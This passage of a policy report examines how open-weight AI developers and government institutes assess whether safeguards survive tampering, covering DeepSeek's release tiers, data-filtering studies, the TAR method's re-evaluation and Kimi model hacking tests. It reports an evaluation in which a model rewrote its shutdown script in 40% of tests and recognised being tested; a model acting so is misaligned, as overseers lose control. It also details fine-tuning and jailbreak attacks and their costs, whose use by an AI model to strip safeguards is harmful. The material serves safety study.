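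DeepSeek can reduce this problem without running a full attack itself. It can check test records for refusals and exclude those answers from the score, or ask outside testers to fine-tune the model. The first option takes little work, but it cannot measure how much further training would increase the model's ability to cause harm.

### The preference for mitigations that last

For L2 models, DeepSeek requires strict use of its mitigations and gives priority to those that remain effective after release. Of everything in the policy, this comes closest to a requirement for tamper resistance. How much it demands depends on what the available mitigations can do once the weights are public:

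| Mitigation | Still present after download? | What a determined attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous material out of the training data | Yes | Find the material and train the model on it, or supply it in a prompt |
| Training the model to behave safely | Yes | Remove much of it with cheap fine-tuning |
| Service-level guardrails | No | Run the model without them |
| Model card and technical report | As information for users | Ignore them |
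| Licence and acceptable-use terms | As legal obligations | Break them on a private machine |
| Monitoring public reports after release | Yes, by DeepSeek | Keep the misuse secret |

Filtering training data is the most promising safeguard for making dangerous knowledge hard to restore. DeepSeek filters its training data, but its policy summary, as 程 describes it, sets no minimum level of tamper resistance for the resulting model. A company could satisfy a preference for more durable safeguards by choosing the more durable of two weak ones.

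A requirement would need to specify an attack budget. For example, DeepSeek could withhold an L2 model unless testers with $100,000 and one month fail to restore a specified ability. Outsiders could then debate whether the assumed attacker was realistic. The current preference leaves the committee to decide what counts as "effective" and which attackers to consider.

程 reports that DeepSeek's licence and acceptable-use terms are supposed to cover harms in all four domains. But ChinaTechNews notes that the company publishes its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which allows people to use and modify them for almost any purpose. DeepSeek would need additional terms to forbid particular uses, and those terms would deter law-abiding companies more than criminals.

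### Tiers that move with the competition

Because DeepSeek compares new models with existing ones, a model's tier can fall without any change to the model. For example, a model that scores 70 on a test is in L2 if the strongest open-weight model scores 60 and the leading controlled model scores 80. If a competitor releases an open-weight model that scores 75 before DeepSeek makes its decision, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

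This rule fits the marginal-risk approach, but it makes DeepSeek's precautions depend partly on the least cautious developer with a capable model. If several developers follow the same rule, one careless release loosens the release conditions for all of them.

For each harm, according to 程, DeepSeek records the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, the marginal contribution and the cumulative contribution. Recording the cumulative contribution should make a series of small increases harder to overlook. However, it would stop a release only if DeepSeek also treated some total as too high, and an L1 model can pass without the red-line analysis, which would be the most natural place to consider that question.

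The tiers could also be too strict. If a model matched the leading controlled models in a domain where none of them is dangerous, DeepSeek would still have to document a margin before publishing it, though that should be easy if the danger is low. The red-line analysis therefore corrects for a tier that is too strict, but no equivalent step corrects for one that is too lenient.

### Concordia AI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

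A week before DeepSeek published its policy, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reported how one of DeepSeek's models behaved with and without guardrails. DeepSeek commissioned the work and agreed the payment in advance. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework that Concordia AI helped write, so the two organisations share some of their thinking.

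Concordia AI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with its April predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In all five areas it examined, DeepSeek V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and the best closed models. The main misuse concerns were hacking and biology. The model could help users find and exploit software flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. It also beat human baselines on some biology tests.

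The loss-of-control result attracted the most attention. In tests of whether the model would accept being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. A company that downloads the weights gets the model without guardrails unless it adds its own, so losing service-level safeguards can harm well-meaning users even when nobody tampers with the model.

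Concordia AI found that the model frequently showed signs of recognising this kind of test, and advised caution in interpreting the results. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or it may treat the shutdown as part of a puzzle, so the 40% figure is not an estimate of how often the model would resist shutdown in ordinary use. The difference between 40% and 12% is more informative, because it suggests that much of the model's good behaviour depends on something downloaders do not receive.

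Concordia AI also used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses, which lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails improved its resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With them, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models and considerably safer than its predecessor.

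The evaluation did not measure tamper resistance, because Concordia AI tested the model through an API and did not retrain its weights. The results without guardrails are therefore for the unmodified model. But if jailbreaks alone can lower the safety scores this much, many attackers would have little need for fine-tuning.

If DeepSeek's new tiers had applied and its own tests had agreed with Concordia AI's, this model would have been in L1 in every domain. DeepSeek could then have published the weights without committee approval and without prioritizing lasting mitigations. Concordia AI itself warns that weaker dangerous abilities do not necessarily mean lower risk in use, and it considers robust safeguards essential for open-weight models.

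Each approach is reasonable for different harms. A skilled hacker gains little from DeepSeek V4 Pro if GLM-5.3 is better and also available, so comparing V4 Pro with other available models is a sensible way to judge that risk. But if a business's automated assistant interferes with its own shutdown procedure, the existence of a more capable model doesn't reduce the harm. For harms like this, DeepSeek would need minimum standards of behaviour at L1 as well.

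### What other developers admit and forbid

In its 2024 technical report on the first Gemma models, Google acknowledged that it could not prevent bad actors from fine-tuning Gemma for malicious purposes, even though its terms of use prohibited such uses. It expected Gemma to have a negligible effect on overall risk because people already had access to larger models. Two years later, Thinking Machines made a similar comparison for Inkling, but supported it with worst-case tests.

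Other developers have tried to forbid tampering. Meta's September 2024 acceptable-use policy for Llama 3.2 prohibits users from deliberately removing safety measures. The version of Nvidia's Open Model License used in 2025 ends a user's rights if they bypass a model's guardrail without replacing it with a substantially similar one that suits their purpose. This rule is more practical than a complete ban because a hospital, for example, may have good reason to replace a general safeguard with one designed for medicine.

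Such terms also give a developer grounds to act against someone who openly sells a model with its safeguards removed, though the developer rarely knows what people do with a model on their own machines.

Many developers don't impose these prohibitions. Alibaba's Qwen3, Mistral 7B and the OLMo models from the non-profit Ai2 were released under the Apache 2.0 licence, and Microsoft's Phi-4 under the MIT licence. Both licences let people retrain a model and distribute the result, and neither forbids removing safeguards. When Mistral released its 7B model in 2023, it said that the version trained to follow instructions had no moderation mechanism, so an attacker had few safeguards to remove.

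Z.ai's joint framework with Concordia AI recommends planning for hostile fine-tuning, which is a stricter approach than the company followed with GLM-5.3.

### Meta's change of position

Meta moved from defending open weights in general to deciding case by case. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an open letter that open-source AI would be safer than the alternatives, partly because more people could examine it. A year later, in a letter about "personal superintelligence", he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

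In February 2025, Meta published its Frontier AI Framework. Meta said it would not release a model that reached "high" risk in cybersecurity or in chemical and biological weapons until mitigations had reduced the risk to "moderate". For an open-weight model, those mitigations would have to survive attempts to remove them, so tamper resistance could be decisive if Meta applied this rule to a dangerous model it wanted to publish.

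Zuckerberg set no such test in his second letter. He wrote that Meta might withhold some models, but did not say whether a more durable safeguard would change the decision. Commercial reasons may also matter, since a company that has spent heavily on a leading model may prefer to sell access to it.

### How close the rules come to a precondition

The developers' positions differ most in what they do after accepting that someone may remove a safeguard:

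| Developer | Position on removal | What it does or relies on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | Assumes that attackers will remove refusals | Fine-tunes the model for harm and compares it with a threshold |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling (2026) | Considers refusals non-durable | Tests versions with refusals suppressed and compares them with existing models |
| Z.ai, joint framework (2026) | Recommends planning for hostile fine-tuning | Recommends estimating the abilities it could bring out |
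| DeepSeek, policy (2026) | Accepts that users can modify weights | Tests without service-level safeguards and prefers lasting mitigations |
| Google, Gemma (2024) | Concedes that it cannot prevent malicious fine-tuning | Relies on terms of use and the availability of larger models |
| Meta, Llama 3.2 (2024) | Forbids removing safety measures | Relies on acceptable-use terms |
| Nvidia, model licence (2025) | Forbids bypassing guardrails without a similar replacement | Ends the user's licence |

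None of these positions requires a safeguard to withstand a specified attack before the developer publishes the weights. OpenAI and Thinking Machines did not need such a requirement for the models they released, because they judged the risk acceptable even if the models' refusals were removed. Meta's and Nvidia's terms apply only after release, when the user already has the weights.

DeepSeek has most of the procedure it would need to make tamper resistance a precondition for release. It assesses public weights separately, reserves its strictest conditions for the most capable models and can refuse a release. It would also have to attack the built-in safeguards, choose an attack budget and decide in advance which result would keep the weights private.

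## Research by government AI institutes on durable safeguards

A developer like DeepSeek would need to know how much tampering a safeguard withstands to make durability a condition of release. AISI, part of the British government, has helped measure this and advised developers on which safeguards to use.

### AISI's August 2025 overview

AISI published its overview of ways to manage the risks of open-weight models in the same month that OpenAI released gpt-oss. The overview covers safeguards inside the model, software that developers can release alongside it, and procedures such as audits and staged release. AISI's safeguards researchers rated each measure and described the ratings as best guesses.

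They considered two measures especially important: filtering the training data, which lowers the risk of a release, and full-access audits, which measure that risk. In a full-access audit, testers can retrain the model as an attacker would, whereas ordinary testers can only send it prompts. AISI says worst-case testing after hostile fine-tuning is a crucial step before publishing weights.

Filtering training data and giving auditors full access to the model work well together. Filtering makes a release safer only if the dangerous knowledge is really missing and hard to restore, and the auditors can check both. AISI thought much less of the safeguards that developers were adding by fine-tuning at the time, which attackers could undo within minutes. It described more durable versions as a major goal for research.

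AISI also lists the option of keeping a high-risk system's weights private, which requires no technical progress. The overview does not define "high-risk" or specify how durable a safeguard must be before a developer can publish such a system. The accompanying checklist is voluntary and contains example questions for summarising how a developer managed the risks of a release.

### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered the training data

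AISI based its preference for filtering partly on an experiment it ran with the non-profit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained several language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, so any large difference between them should come from the filtering.

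The filter had two stages. The first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which an AI model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept. In the second stage, a small classifier judged whether the other documents concerned dangerous biology. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the language model.

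For the strictest version of the filter, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, about 8% of those in the main training phase. This removed a lot of harmless biology along with the dangerous material.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The test is easy to game, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, on which the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

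### How much fine-tuning the models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models resisted even the longest attacks, which ran for about 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

Circuit breaking is a safeguard that trains a model so that dangerous text disrupts its internal processing. It quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while models whose training data had been filtered to remove dangerous material still lacked knowledge of that material after the same fine-tuning. A company that adapts a model to its own documents is therefore much less likely to remove the safeguard by accident if the model relies on filtering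 rather than circuit breaking.

When the University of Oxford (2025) announced the study, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts." This claim holds only for the attempts the researchers made. According to the study, 10,000 training steps is not very many, because anyone able to run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost.

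In a later study with several AISI authors, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated that one run of this attack takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs about $50. They concluded that an attacker could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues, however, reported that their models were still resistant at the end of the attack, so full reversal might take a longer run, though even one ten times as long would cost only about $500.

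The attacker also needs suitable text to train on, and getting it may be the larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection of documents, which, together with the related tests, had cost its makers more than $200,000 to create. An attacker starting from nothing might therefore have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Truly dangerous material could be even harder to assemble, but an attacker who managed it could share both the dataset and the retrained model.

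### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt defeats filtering. They wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well without fine-tuning.

Circuit breaking made the models bad at using dangerous text in a prompt, even when the text contained the answer. Combining it with filtering therefore protected against more kinds of attack than either method did alone. But no model withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied such text in a prompt.

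O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds less danger when a person could easily find the same information by searching. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search for technical information better than novices do, and suggest that the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would still be a worse assistant than an unfiltered one, even with access to the web. They knew of no test of this in large models.

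Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Models trained on text without toxic language did not become durably polite, and some were easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because rudeness or willingness to help with a crime requires no precise facts, whereas detailed virology comes from a few documents. They also tried to teach models false biology, but this often raised the filtered models' scores on the test of dangerous knowledge.

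### Filtering in larger models

Most of the later experiments used models smaller than 6.9 billion parameters, but several compared a range of sizes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to prevent them from learning medicine, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which O'Brien and colleagues had removed, and so kept more of the useful text.

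Filtering had a larger effect in larger models. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Token filtering was also ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as a leading method for removing knowledge from a trained model. Maiwald and colleagues report that a 2026 study by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues found the same pattern in language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

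Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins. Scientists use these models to predict how a mutation will change a protein, but someone could misuse them to design a more dangerous virus. Developers usually publish the models' weights, and some exclude viral data from training as a safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but barely affected their performance on other tasks, and this difference was greater in larger models.

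They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until the models matched unfiltered ones of the same size. The next table shows how much computation this took for one group of viral proteins on which performance was especially slow to recover. An exaFLOP is 10^18 arithmetic operations.

| Parameters | Computing needed | Cost at $4 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | About $1 |
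| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

For the viruses that Maiwald and colleagues classed as pathogens of concern, recovery in the 650-million-parameter model took less than half as much computing, costing about $4 to $6. This excludes the cost of finding the data, but most of the relevant protein sequences are already public. Someone attacking such a model therefore doesn't face the difficulty of finding data, which might protect a filtered language model.

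The cost rises with model size, which is encouraging, but it may not rise enough to stop attackers. If it grew in proportion to size, restoring a model of one trillion parameters would cost roughly $16,000 to $26,000, which a criminal group could afford. This is a very rough guess because it extends the trend more than 300-fold and assumes that language models behave like protein models. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also have to restrict access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them.

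Other results also suggest that success depends on the details:

- Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on weapons of mass destruction at Anthropic. This cut a model's score on a test of harmful abilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and preserved its useful abilities.
- Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, examined filtering in models trained on biological data. Scale AI, which took part, reports that harmful knowledge may survive in a model's hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it.
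- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering. While training a model on filtered text, they regularly adjusted its weights to make it worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens to undo this as to undo filtering alone.

If the 20-fold increase carried over to dangerous biology in a model the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, the compute for an attack would cost about $1,000 instead of $50. Getting enough data might be a bigger problem for the attacker, who would need about 6 billion tokens on a subject where good text is scarce.

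The best open-weight models are far larger than any of these. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI's attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss made little measurable difference.

### The research agenda for release decisions

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* has 22 authors, four of whom work at AISI. The version that Casper and colleagues published in a journal in March 2026 lists 16 unsolved problems, several of which limit what a developer can claim about a safeguard before release.

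It is unclear whether filtering training data can work where dangerous and useful abilities overlap, as they do in hacking and computer defence. A model might also work out dangerous facts from harmless text that passed the filter, in which case a developer could remove every document on a forbidden subject and still publish a model that understood it. Larger models may need stricter filtering because they learn more from each example, so a few missed documents might be enough to teach them the subject.

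How to measure tamper resistance is just as unsettled. Testers can measure an attack by its training steps, tokens, computing or human effort, and a safeguard may look strong by one measure and weak by another. The outcome also depends on settings such as how strongly each step changes the weights, and it is impractical to test every combination. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that do well on the test in use. They also consider it unclear whether anyone can build enough tamper resistance into a model to create a meaningful barrier.

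They also looked for technical ways to widen access gradually. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers, tie the model to approved chips, or encrypt it so that it works only with the developer's help. Splitting a model slows it down, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the part kept back. Current encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. These options fall short of an open-weight release but could serve as steps towards one.

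Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025, each from a different organisation. Six developers mentioned filtering or selecting training data for safety, although some were describing later stages of training. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, for gpt-oss. None of the ten developers mentioned training for tamper resistance or a staged release. Developers may have done work they did not report, but outsiders could not have judged the durability of the other nine models' safeguards from these documents. Casper and colleagues add that private companies have little incentive to develop durable safeguards, because the research is risky and any safeguard will eventually fail.

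### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the model's weights. The two institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking ability while Moonshot still controlled access to the model.

The first test was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking in June. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

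The second test simulated a break-in to a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

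UK AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' service-level safeguards, so the scores may overstate what attackers could get from those models. GLM-5.2 is a more useful comparison for assessing marginal risk, and Kimi K3 scored higher than it on both tests.

The assessment did not measure tamper resistance. It reports no fine-tuning or other changes to the weights, and its only finding on safeguards is that they did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting the attacks. As with GLM-5.3, testing how durable the model's refusals were would have added little. Fine-tuning could still have shown how much an attacker might improve the model's hacking ability, which OpenAI tried to find out for gpt-oss.

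The two institutes made no recommendation about the release. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence. AISI had said in July that it would retest the model once the weights were public, with the hacking tests it had used on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Funding, trends reports and other countries

UK AISI also funds outside research. According to its list of posts, the Alignment Project, which it runs with partners, chose its first 60 projects in February 2026 and had reached £27 million in total funding. An earlier programme on systemic safety, meaning society's ability to cope with AI, offered grants of up to £200,000 and named 20 recipients in April 2025. Both programmes have much wider aims than tamper resistance, so their totals are a poor guide to how much money goes to durable safeguards.

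UK AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of its evaluations. AISI later measured the lag between open-weight and closed models, which gives an estimate of how soon an ability will spread but not of how well a safeguard would contain it. Much of AISI's safeguards work concerns closed models. Judging by their titles and summaries, only one of 13 posts that AISI lists from its Red Team between February 2025 and September 2026 is specifically about open-weight models.

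In October 2026, AISI also tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, keeping a tool's weights private gives less protection than it seems to, because an attacker could have an agent rebuild the tool.

Institutes elsewhere have mostly measured what open-weight models can do. CAISI, the American partner in the Kimi K3 assessment, had earlier evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. According to NIST, the model performed only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 in tests of hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute both tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.3 after its release.

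In China, the work is closer to rule-making. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, recommends that open-source developers and communities cooperate on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying who is responsible for security. They also note that many procedures in the risk framework from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory depend on the developer still being able to monitor or withdraw a model, so they need adapting for open weights.

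AISI has agreements to cooperate with Germany and Australia, among others. It also belongs to an international network of institutes, which met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common practices for evaluating AI.

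## When a claim of tamper resistance gives false assurance

A developer who believes that attackers can't remove a safeguard may publish a model it would otherwise have withheld. If the belief is wrong, the developer can't take the weights back. A poorly supported claim of durability can therefore do more harm than no claim, because without one the developer would have to assume that the safeguard will fail.

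### The cost of trusting a mistaken claim

Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model would bring benefits worth 100 units. The model would also do 500 units of harm if attackers removed its safeguards, and none if the safeguards held. Withholding the model counts as zero. If q is the probability that the safeguards fail, the expected value of publishing is:

100 − 500q

Publishing is worthwhile only if q is below 20%. A developer who assumes failure sets q to 100%, gets −400 and withholds the weights. Another developer reads a study that puts q at 5%, gets +75 and publishes. The outcome depends on whether the study is right:

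| True chance of failure | Developer who trusts the study | Developer who assumes failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +75 | 0 |
| 90% | −350 | 0 |

A developer loses 75 units if it withholds the model needlessly and 350 if it publishes because it wrongly trusted the study. If it is unsure which row applies, it should publish only if it is more than 82% (350/425) confident in the study.

The loss is this large because nobody can repair the safeguard. Suppose the 500 units of harm would build up evenly over 50 months. If a developer made the same mistake with a closed model but fixed the safeguard after three months, the harm would be at most 30 units. The expected value would be 100 − 0.9 × 30 = +73, so trusting the study would have done little damage.

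Mistaken trust in a model's refusals also matters much less if the developer tests the model with those refusals removed, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss.

Even when a claim of tamper resistance is not the deciding factor in a release, it can weaken other precautions. A company that trusts its safeguards may skip the worst-case test or give defenders less warning. A committee like DeepSeek's might count the safeguard towards the safety margin of a dangerous model. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) warn in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that flawed evaluations can give policymakers as well as developers a false sense of security.

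### TAR and its changing claims

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is the best-known attempt to build a durable safeguard into a finished model. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied it to the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. They wanted the model to fail at weapons-related questions on biology, chemistry and hacking, even after an attacker had fine-tuned it.

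TAR starts with an ordinary safeguard that suppresses the dangerous knowledge. It then simulates short fine-tuning attacks on the model, over and over, and adjusts the weights so that the attacks achieve less. In simplified form, the training looks for weights θ that minimise:

λ₁ × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

The terms are:

- **attack(θ)** is the model after a simulated attack.
- **L_TR** is low if the attacked model still performs badly on the dangerous subject.
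- **E** is the average over the attacks used in training.
- **L_retain** is low if the model keeps its other abilities.
- **λ₁** and **λ₂** set how much weight each goal receives.

The average covers only the attacks that the developer thought to simulate, so the developer needs to test whether the safeguard resists others. Tamirisa and colleagues simulated attacks of 64 training steps, then tested the finished model with 28 attacks, most of which lasted 1,000 steps and some of which lasted 5,000.

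TAR's results looked strong on the multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. After the attacks, the protected model averaged 31.3% in biology, 27.6% in chemistry and 29.5% in hacking, while an unprotected model scored 47.8% in chemistry and 46.4% in hacking. TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. Attempts to get harmful answers from the attacked model succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

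In early versions of the paper, published from August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that the safeguard withstood "thousands" of fine-tuning steps. On 14 October, they announced in the project's code repository that they had found a data contamination problem. The data meant to preserve the model's harmless abilities had included a lot of biology, so the training had been protecting some of the knowledge it was supposed to suppress. They trained a new model and asked people to use it for evaluations. In the version for ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, they claimed resistance to "hundreds" of steps.

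The change from thousands of steps to hundreds makes little difference to an attacker's budget. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200, while Maiwald and colleagues put it at about $50. The models in that study were slightly smaller than the one protected by TAR. If each step cost about the same, 5,000 steps would cost $25 to $100, and 500 steps would cost $2.50 to $10. Neither amount would stop anyone who seriously wanted a weapon, but a reader who knows only the number of steps could easily think the barrier is much higher.

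### What happened when other researchers repeated the tests

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues at Princeton University and Google re-examined TAR and a similar safeguard called RepNoise. They tested only fine-tuning, the type of attack that the inventors had said their methods could resist. Small changes in the test conditions could reverse the results, and sometimes so could random variation between two runs of the same attack.

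Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on the corrected TAR model, five times each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of them failed completely and that the third worked only in part. In the repeats, the best run of every attack raised the biology score above 60%, close to the original Llama model's score. The published scores were within the range that Qi and colleagues observed, so nothing suggests that Tamirisa and colleagues misreported them, but their tests did not include the runs in which the attacks worked.

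Such a miss is easy to explain. If an attack has a probability p of succeeding in any one run, the chance that n independent runs all fail is:

(1 − p)^n

An attack that works 30% of the time has a 70% chance of failing in a single test, a 17% chance of failing in all of five tests, and a 3% chance of failing in all of ten. A tester who runs the attack once will therefore usually conclude that the safeguard works, but an attacker can keep trying and use the best result.

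Averaging results across attacks also hid a weakness in TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that one class of fine-tuning attack, which accounted for two of the 28 attacks they tried, still defeated it, but their main results reported the average over all 28. Suppose that 26 attacks leave a model at 27% and two restore it to 60%. The average is 29.4%, which looks like a near-complete success for the defence, although an attacker who picks the right method gets 60%. Qi and colleagues also point out that 20 of the 28 biology attacks were variations on one approach using the same dataset, so the testing was narrower than the total suggests.

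The two safeguards may not have removed dangerous knowledge. Both models regained much of the supposedly missing ability after fine-tuning on unrelated material, which could not have taught it. The knowledge was apparently still in the weights, and the safeguard training had only made it harder to reach. A developer who announced that such a model "does not know" dangerous biology would be wrong, and a customer might restore the knowledge by accident while fine-tuning it for something else.

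TAR also damaged the model in ways that the original tests had not shown. The following scores from Qi and colleagues are for the unprotected model and the corrected TAR model:

| Measure | Without TAR | With corrected TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics problems | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming problems | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered, in one test of refusals | 22.2% | 32.2% |

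The model protected with TAR often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It was also more likely to answer harmful requests outside the subject TAR was meant to block. A developer who used the method to reduce the risk of biological weapons might therefore have increased other kinds of misuse, and would have had a product few people wanted.

None of this led to a dangerous release. Meta had already published the Llama model without TAR, so an attacker could ignore the protected copy. But TAR's inventors had presented it as a step towards releasing open-weight models safely, and the re-evaluation came about four months after the first code release. A developer who had relied on TAR in September 2024 to protect a more dangerous model would have learned of its weaknesses in December, when copies were already circulating.

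The earlier example shows how much waiting for outside tests can be worth. If a developer is 90% confident in the study, publishing at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 75 − 0.1 × 350 = 32.5 units. A perfectly reliable test would let the developer publish only if the study is right, which raises the expected value to 0.9 × 75 = 67.5 units. The test is therefore worth up to 35 units, even to a developer this confident. Real tests are less reliable and worth less, but they can justify a few months' delay without finding every weakness.

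The record of related defences gives little reason for 90% confidence. Qi and colleagues compare durable safeguards with defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. After a decade of research, attackers still regularly broke these defences, even ones published at leading conferences, by making small changes to their methods. The conference version of their paper, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, cautions against relying too heavily on durable safeguards "in their current state".

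### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the hacking skills it kept

The question arose again in October 2026 with the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model about 350 times the size of the one that TAR protected. Moonshot offered the model through its own services for almost two weeks before publishing the weights. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the text and practice environments it used to develop the model, while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot said it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

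K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Moonshot's launch post on the Kimi website. Moonshot could therefore keep cyber material out of the later training, but not out of the training that had already produced Kimi K3. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before training began.

Moonshot measured the effect with an unpublished test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

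| Model | Score on Moonshot's exploit test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the filter | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The new model gained 47.7 points over its predecessor with the filter and would have gained 57.2 without it, so about five sixths of the improvement in hacking remained. General programming skill probably accounts for much of what remained. An attacker who moves from Kimi K3 to the released K3.1 Pro still gets a far more capable tool, although the filter looks more effective if one counts failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of the test.

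These scores are not comparable with the ones UK AISI and CAISI reported for Kimi K3, because Moonshot's test is separate from ExploitBench. NIST describes ExploitBench as a public benchmark developed by Carnegie Mellon University.

Moonshot has not published a test of whether fine-tuning restores the lost 9.5 points. This matters because Moonshot's aim concerns what people can do with the public weights, which they can retrain. The unfiltered version shows that the same base model can reach 90.5% with Moonshot's data and computing power, but not how much an attacker with fewer resources could recover. OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss better at hacking produced only a small gain, so recovery is not certain. But K3.1 Pro starts at 81% and may need little further training.

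The missing test matters to the release only if Moonshot's limit falls between the scores of the filtered and unfiltered models, and Moonshot's stated aim gives no number. If the limit corresponded to 95% on the exploit test, Moonshot could have published the unfiltered model, and the filter's durability would be irrelevant. If it were 75%, even the filtered model would be too dangerous. If it were 85%, only the filtered model would pass, so the release would be justified only if attackers could not restore about half of what the filter had removed.

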